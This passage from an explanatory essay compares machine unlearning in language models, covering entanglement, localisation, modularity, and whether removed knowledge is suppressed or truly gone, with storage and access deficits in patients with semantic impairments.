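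The neighbouring subjects are a harder test, because the unlearning methods did nothing to protect them. Masking had also separated them from biology only about two thirds as much as it had the retained subjects. Even so, the advantage under Weighted Gradient Ascent was about as large as for the retained subjects. RMU harmed medicine and chemistry so little in all of the models that the experiment may not have been able to detect a difference.

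Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking changes how a model trains and may affect other properties that matter for unlearning. Localisation is an obvious candidate, since masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights. An unlearning method can benefit from this even if it isn't given the location of those weights, because gradients from biology texts will tend to be largest there.

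The models' starting points may also matter. The fully masked model had the same design as the one in *Beyond Data Filtering*, which was poor at biology even before ablation, so it probably had less knowledge to lose. Measuring each model's rise from its own starting loss corrects for this only partly, because a 0.4 rise in loss may represent a different amount of knowledge in a model that had little to begin with. The researchers also trained only one model at each level of masking. They repeated the unlearning with five random seeds, but that doesn't show how much two models with the same training would differ.

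The experiment is still the most direct evidence that shared structure contributes to collateral damage. Separation reduced the damage for three methods that work in very different ways, and neither the texts nor the choice of method can explain the reduction. The size of the benefit is less certain, since it ranged from 1.3 to 4 times.

### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

Limiting unlearning to the weights that seem to hold the target knowledge may not by itself reduce the damage. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested three published methods for finding those weights. The methods selected among value vectors, the sets of numbers that feed-forward units add to the running total when they are active. Each method picked the 10 per cent of vectors that seemed most relevant to a set of facts about invented authors, and unlearning then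 changed only those. In both language models tested, changing a random 10 per cent gave a better overall balance between forgetting and retention than using any of the three methods.

The methods might simply have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues made sure they knew the right ones:

1. They trained a model on the facts it was meant to keep, allowing every weight to change.
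2. They chose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and taught the model the facts it was meant to forget, allowing only those vectors to change.
3. They made the model unlearn those facts, changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

Unlearning applied where a fact is stored had no detectable advantage over unlearning applied elsewhere in the network. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the average scores for the two locations never differed by more than 0.007 on a 0-to-1 scale of the balance between forgetting and retention. With only five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but not a large one. Apparently, a change elsewhere in the network can cancel the effect of the stored fact just as well.

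The distinction between localisation and entanglement suggests a reason. Lee and colleagues knew which vectors held the target facts, but those vectors had also contributed to everything else the model had learned, including the facts it was meant to keep. Because they were no less entangled than other vectors, there was little reason to expect changes to them to do less harm.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found a benefit from greater separation. They taught models of 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of 1,200 invented people, split into six groups. In most of the network, each group's details could change only that group's own 5 per cent of the weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the details to forget and the details to keep went into different weights.

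The researchers could then measure whether unlearning changed the right weights. They scored every weight by how unlearning had changed it, then calculated the probability that a weight holding the target details scored higher than one that did not, where chance is 0.5. When the 1-billion-parameter model was made to unlearn email addresses, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses very well. A simple method that the researchers restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915. It removed the addresses slightly better, preserved more of the other people's details and did less harm to general ability. Fewer of the addresses returned after retraining, though for phone numbers and driver's licences the two methods were equally resistant to retraining.

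This result does not contradict Lee and colleagues. The restricted method worked on weights that had never learned the retained people's details, so it had the advantage of both separation and location. SimNPO, the main comparison, also has a different objective, so the choice of weights is not the only difference. Running the restricted method on a random set of weights of the same size, as Lee and colleagues did, would be a fairer test of location alone.

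Location may matter more when it means a stage of processing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024) edited three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to change facts such as which sport an athlete plays. To find where a model looks up the sport, they trained simple classifiers to predict it from the activity after each layer, and chose the feed-forward layers where the predictions rapidly improved. They compared editing these layers with editing the same number of weights in components chosen for their effect on the final answer.

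Both kinds of edit could change the answer to the original question. When the researchers asked for the sport in a multiple-choice question instead, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited the other way. After retraining on half of the altered facts, they recovered about 20 per cent of the other half, while the others recovered as much as 63 per cent. Guo and colleagues think that methods based on the final answer tend to find the components that put a retrieved fact into words, so the model can still retrieve the fact by another route.

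The benefit for neighbouring facts was smaller. In a second set of facts, edits in the lookup layers spread slightly less often to similar facts that should have stayed the same. When the task was to change every basketball player's sport, for example, most edit locations worked about equally well. Targeting the right stage therefore seems to make an edit more thorough, but there is less evidence that it makes the edit more selective.

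### Does ordinary training produce separate parts?

On the domain-specific account, E.W. could lose knowledge of animals alone because the brain had evolved a separate circuit for it. By analogy, the networks with built-in parts support one step of that argument, that a system with a separate part can lose one subject with less harm to others. They don't show whether a brain has such parts, or whether a language model develops them without help, because in each network a designer chose the subject, labelled the texts and decided which weights could learn from them.

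Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, looked for separate parts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. They recorded which experts the model used for different kinds of text and assembled six families of 16 experts, three for languages and three for abilities. They fixed these families, and what each was supposed to do, before ablating anything. A family counted as a separate part only if ablating it did more harm than ablating 16 random experts, and at least three times as much harm to its own kind of text as to any other kind of the same broad type.

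| Family ablated | Rise in loss on its own texts | Upper range for random experts | Largest rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | Not given |

Arabic, Spanish and maths passed on these figures, but only Arabic still passed after the researchers allowed for sampling error. The maths loss also no longer looked selective on exam questions, where ablating the maths family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points in maths and 11 in general reasoning. Those two tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the exact figures are unreliable.

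Ordinary training can therefore produce a part that researchers can remove with fairly little damage to other abilities, as it did for faces in the image networks. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates easily because it has its own script and vocabulary, while maths, code and general reasoning share much of the same processing. They did not test any scientific subject. Biology and chemistry have no script of their own and share many words and methods, so they are probably harder to separate than Arabic in an ordinary model.

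## Is the lost knowledge gone, or only out of reach?

When ablation or unlearning lowers a model's score on a subject, the score alone does not show whether the knowledge is gone or the model can no longer reach it. Neuropsychologists have the same problem with patients. Someone who can't say what a parrot is may have lost the knowledge (a storage deficit) or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it (an access deficit).

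### Signs of lost storage and blocked access

Warrington and Shallice proposed ways of telling the two apart in 1979. Researchers now look mainly for four signs.

| Sign | Storage deficit | Access deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests of the same items | The same items fail every time | Different items fail each time |
| How common the word is | Common words survive much better | Common words have little or no advantage |
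| Pace of testing | Little effect | Worse when questions follow quickly |
| Cues, such as the first sound of a name | Little help | Often helpful |

If knowledge is gone, a second attempt or a hint can't bring it back. Knowledge of common words is probably stored more strongly, so it can survive partial damage. If retrieval needs time to recover after each use, questions asked in quick succession should make it fail more often.

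Warrington and Shallice tested the first sign with 40 simple drawings, mostly of objects, which J.B.R. tried to identify twice in one day. They measured how well the two sets of results agreed with the contingency coefficient:

*C* = √(χ² / (χ² + *N*))

Here *N* is the number of items, and χ² grows as the agreement departs from chance. When each result is either right or wrong, *C* can't exceed 0.71. J.B.R. scored 0.61. He identified about 27 of the 40 drawings each time, so this score means that about 36 drawings had the same result on both occasions, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

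His results for the drawings agreed much less with his results for the spoken names of the same things. *C* was only 0.26, not significantly different from zero. Drawing and name had the same result for about 28 of the 40 items, compared with 24 expected by chance. S.B.Y.'s results were less clear. He was consistent when he was retested on the drawings (0.48) and the names (0.33), but the agreement between drawings and names was 0.15 in one session and 0.49 in another.

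Warrington and Shallice concluded that both men had degraded knowledge in two separate stores, one visual and one verbal. However, the coefficient is only meaningful when a patient gets a fair number of items right and a fair number wrong. J.B.R. and S.B.Y. identified almost no living things, so the evidence of consistency covers only objects, the category they had mostly kept, and does not show whether J.B.R.'s knowledge of parrots was gone.

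A network can also fail consistently because it can't reach knowledge it still has. In one of Farah and McClelland's experiments, cutting connections from the name units left the network's knowledge intact, but many names could no longer activate it. Those connections stayed cut, so the same names would have failed on every test.

### Patients who seem to have lost access

V.E.R., who had more trouble with objects than with animals, showed signs of an access deficit. Warrington and McCarthy (1983), in *Category Specific Access Dysphasia*, based this diagnosis on how consistent her responses were and how the pace of testing affected them. They suggested that her system for understanding words became refractory for only some categories, meaning that it responded poorly for a while after use. They reached a similar diagnosis in their later study of Y.O.T., whose errors were inconsistent and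 depended on the pace of testing and on how similar in meaning the items were.

If these diagnoses are right, J.B.R. and V.E.R. may differ in the kind of fault as well as in the category it affects. V.E.R.'s results would then be weaker evidence about where the brain stores knowledge of objects, because that knowledge may have survived.

### Do the signs occur together?

The signs would be most useful if each patient showed all those of one deficit and none of the other. Some group comparisons come close. Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, compared people with semantic dementia and people with semantic aphasia, in which a left-hemisphere stroke makes it hard to use knowledge of both words and pictures. Earlier studies had found that people with semantic dementia tend to fail on the same items across tests, do much better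 with common words and gain little from cues. People with semantic aphasia are less consistent, often benefit from cues and may do no better with common words.

Rogers and colleagues attribute semantic aphasia to a fault in control, the process that selects the knowledge a task requires. This could explain why people with semantic aphasia show no advantage for common words. According to *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition*, common words occur in many different contexts, so they are more ambiguous and choosing the right meaning takes more control. The same paper suggests that people with semantic dementia may retain common words partly because they keep encountering them during the illness. The effect of word frequency may therefore reflect continued practice as well as how strongly the words were originally stored.

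Other results fit the scheme less well. In *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia*, Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015) gave 13 people with semantic aphasia and eight with Wernicke's aphasia a standard test of access, in which patients repeatedly match words to a small set of related pictures. The right answer on one trial becomes a wrong choice on the next, so competition between the items builds up. The researchers did not select patients for this effect. Both groups had trouble understanding words, but only patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, got worse with repetition. A patient can therefore have other signs of an access deficit without this one.

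Consistency also depends on which tests researchers compare. Thompson and colleagues note that people with semantic aphasia are highly consistent between words and pictures, but not between tasks that need different amounts of control. J.B.R., whose deficit Warrington and Shallice attributed to storage, was inconsistent between words and pictures.

A patient can also have both problems, with some knowledge lost and some only hard to reach. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three people who failed on the same items in naming and matching, a sign that the knowledge was lost. But they also named far fewer pictures of things they still knew when each picture was shown for 20 milliseconds instead of 300, which suggests a problem with access. The drop was larger than in people with Alzheimer's disease, so slow perception common to dementias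 does not fully explain it.

Cues can have effects that don't show up in a count of correct answers. In *Facilitating Word Retrieval in Aphasia*, 15 people with aphasia named pictures about 5 per cent faster after hearing a related sound, but no more accurately.

Rapp and Caramazza (1993), in *On the distinction between deficits of access and deficits of storage*, object more generally that any criteria for classifying patients depend on a theory of how the damaged system works. There is still no agreed theory of access. The review *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation* lists four main theories of access deficits after stroke and concludes that none explains all the findings. The distinction between access and storage is especially hard to draw in a network like Farah and McClelland's, where the same connections store knowledge and retrieve it.

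Clinicians can still learn more by combining signs. *The semantic storage loss score* looks for items that a patient can neither name after hearing the start of the word, such as "os" for ostrich, nor match to a picture. Failing both tests on the same item is stronger evidence of lost knowledge than failing only one, though it can't rule out a permanently blocked route to knowledge that is still there.

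### Relearning during brain damage

A patient who regains many facts after a little practice may have kept some trace of them, or may simply have relearned them. *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (Jarvis, Klar and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have shown relearning after sudden injuries such as strokes, but that there is much less support for it in semantic dementia.

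Jarvis and colleagues used a small network to test whether relearning might still shape the errors in semantic dementia. People with this disease first confuse closely related things, such as two kinds of bird, and only later broader classes. The network learned the features of objects arranged in a hierarchy, from broad classes down to individual items. The researchers then deleted hidden units one at a time, either without retraining the network or with 200 rounds of retraining after each deletion. The table gives the error as a percentage of a naive model's error.

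| | Broadest features | Most specific features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network, no relearning | 58% | 80% |
| Linear network, relearning | 0% | 63% |
| Nonlinear hidden units, no relearning | 52% | 85% |
| Nonlinear hidden units, relearning | 3% | 63% |

Without relearning, the network lost broad and specific knowledge together, but with relearning it kept almost all of its broad knowledge and lost mainly the specific features, as patients do.

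The mathematics of a linear network helps explain this. With *k* hidden units, such a network can make at most *k* independent distinctions between items. Before retraining, each unit may contribute to many distinctions, so deleting one can harm them all. Retraining reduces the total error most by using the remaining units for distinctions that affect many items and features, such as animals versus plants. That leaves too few units to tell every bird from every other bird.

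The network's errors also depended on how often each item appeared during relearning. When the researchers showed it some items twice as often as others, it began to assign features of the frequent items to the less frequent ones, much as patients overuse familiar names.

Relearning is a sufficient explanation in this network, but others are possible. An earlier hub-and-spoke model reproduced many of the errors of semantic dementia without relearning. Jarvis and colleagues limit their claim to networks with linear outputs, which give a graded value for each feature. Their explanation also depends on patients continuing to relearn as the disease progresses, and the evidence for this is weak.

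Many unlearning procedures also combine damage with repair, because they train on the retain set. By analogy, a model made to unlearn biology might lose finer distinctions but keep broad facts that also appear in the retained texts, such as the fact that viruses cause disease. This pattern would come from the repair as well as the removal.

### Suppression and removal in unlearned models

The same question arises for unlearned models, where training may have removed the knowledge or only suppressed it, leaving it in the model but unused. Several studies have found that much apparently unlearned knowledge returns after limited further training, sometimes on seemingly unrelated material. This suggests suppression, but further training can also teach a model something new. A language model may even work out a missing fact from others it was meant to keep.

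Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, avoided much of this ambiguity by studying networks that classify small pictures. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They compared unlearned networks with a network trained from scratch without those pictures. That network could have learned about aeroplanes in general, but not from the forget set.

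The pictures had to be unusual. A network will still correctly classify a typical picture of an aeroplane that it has never seen, because it resembles other pictures of aeroplanes. Its score on typical pictures would be nearly perfect before and after any further training, so we would learn nothing from comparing the two scores.

| | Accuracy on the forget set | After further training without the forget set |
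|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | About 50% | About 50% |
| Several unlearning methods | About 50% | Nearly 100% |

Before the further training, the two kinds of network performed similarly on this test. Afterwards, many of the unlearned networks classified almost every forgotten picture correctly, though none of those pictures were in the training. The other network received the same further training and did not improve, so new learning can't explain the recovery, and the unlearned networks must have kept information about the pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same contrast with unusual pictures from all the classes, a larger network and other collections of pictures.

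They also looked for signs of suppression in the weights. One was the distance that unlearning had moved the weights from their original values. Methods that barely moved them tended to be the ones whose forgotten pictures came back. The researchers also mixed the original weights *w*₀ and the unlearned weights *w*₁ in different proportions:

*w*(α) = (1 − α) × *w*₀ + α × *w*₁

As α goes from 0 to 1, the network changes gradually from the original to the unlearned one. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original network and the one trained from scratch. It did not collapse for the methods most prone to recovery, which suggests that their networks were still close variants of the original. Distance was a more reliable sign than the collapse in accuracy.

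A large distance does not prove that the knowledge was removed, however. Shuffling the units in a layer along with their connections would change the weights a lot without changing what the network computes. Distance is informative here because the methods did not make arbitrary changes of that kind.

Pushing the weights away from their original values while training on the retain set made the lost knowledge much harder to recover. But the methods that resisted recovery best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. Wybitul and colleagues' results on language models fit this trade-off. Weight Divergence Regularization, which uses nearly the same approach, did far more damage to retained subjects than RMU did. Siddiqui and colleagues expect methods like RMU, which don't push the weights away, to resist recovery poorly. Some of RMU's apparent precision may therefore come from suppressing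 knowledge instead of removing it.

### Which clinical signs work on a model?

We learn little by repeating a question to a language model, because it gives the same answer every time unless it chooses words at random. We learn more by asking for the same fact in different ways, as Peleg and colleagues showed with indirect questions about the Challenger disaster.

The pace of questioning has no obvious counterpart in a model, because its weights don't need time to recover between questions. The nearest equivalent to Thompson and colleagues' test would be a long conversation about a few related facts, in which earlier answers might interfere with later ones. Nobody seems to have tried this with unlearned models.

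Researchers have done some testing of cues in networks. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory* describes a simulation of picture naming with separate levels for concepts, words and sounds. Hints about meaning could improve naming even after very heavy damage to the connections between levels, but they stopped helping at 60 to 70 per cent damage to the concept and word levels themselves. The clinical scheme predicts this pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant.

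In a language model, a cue may give away part of the answer. This may have happened when Shah and colleagues added related names to their questions. Giving the same questions to a model never trained on the subject would show how much the names alone help.

The effect of frequency is the hardest sign to carry over from patients to networks. The closest property researchers have tested is how well connected a fact is to others in the same subject. Well-connected facts survive better than others after WHP, which Shah and colleagues interpret as suppression that leaves the routes to the knowledge intact. After gradient ascent, well-connected facts suffer greater loss, which they interpret as damage to the knowledge itself. In patients, an advantage for common words suggests lost storage, and a missing or reversed advantage suggests blocked access. If connectedness works like frequency, this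 clinical rule would give the opposite diagnosis for both methods. A comparison with models never trained on the facts, like the one Siddiqui and colleagues made, could show which interpretation is right.
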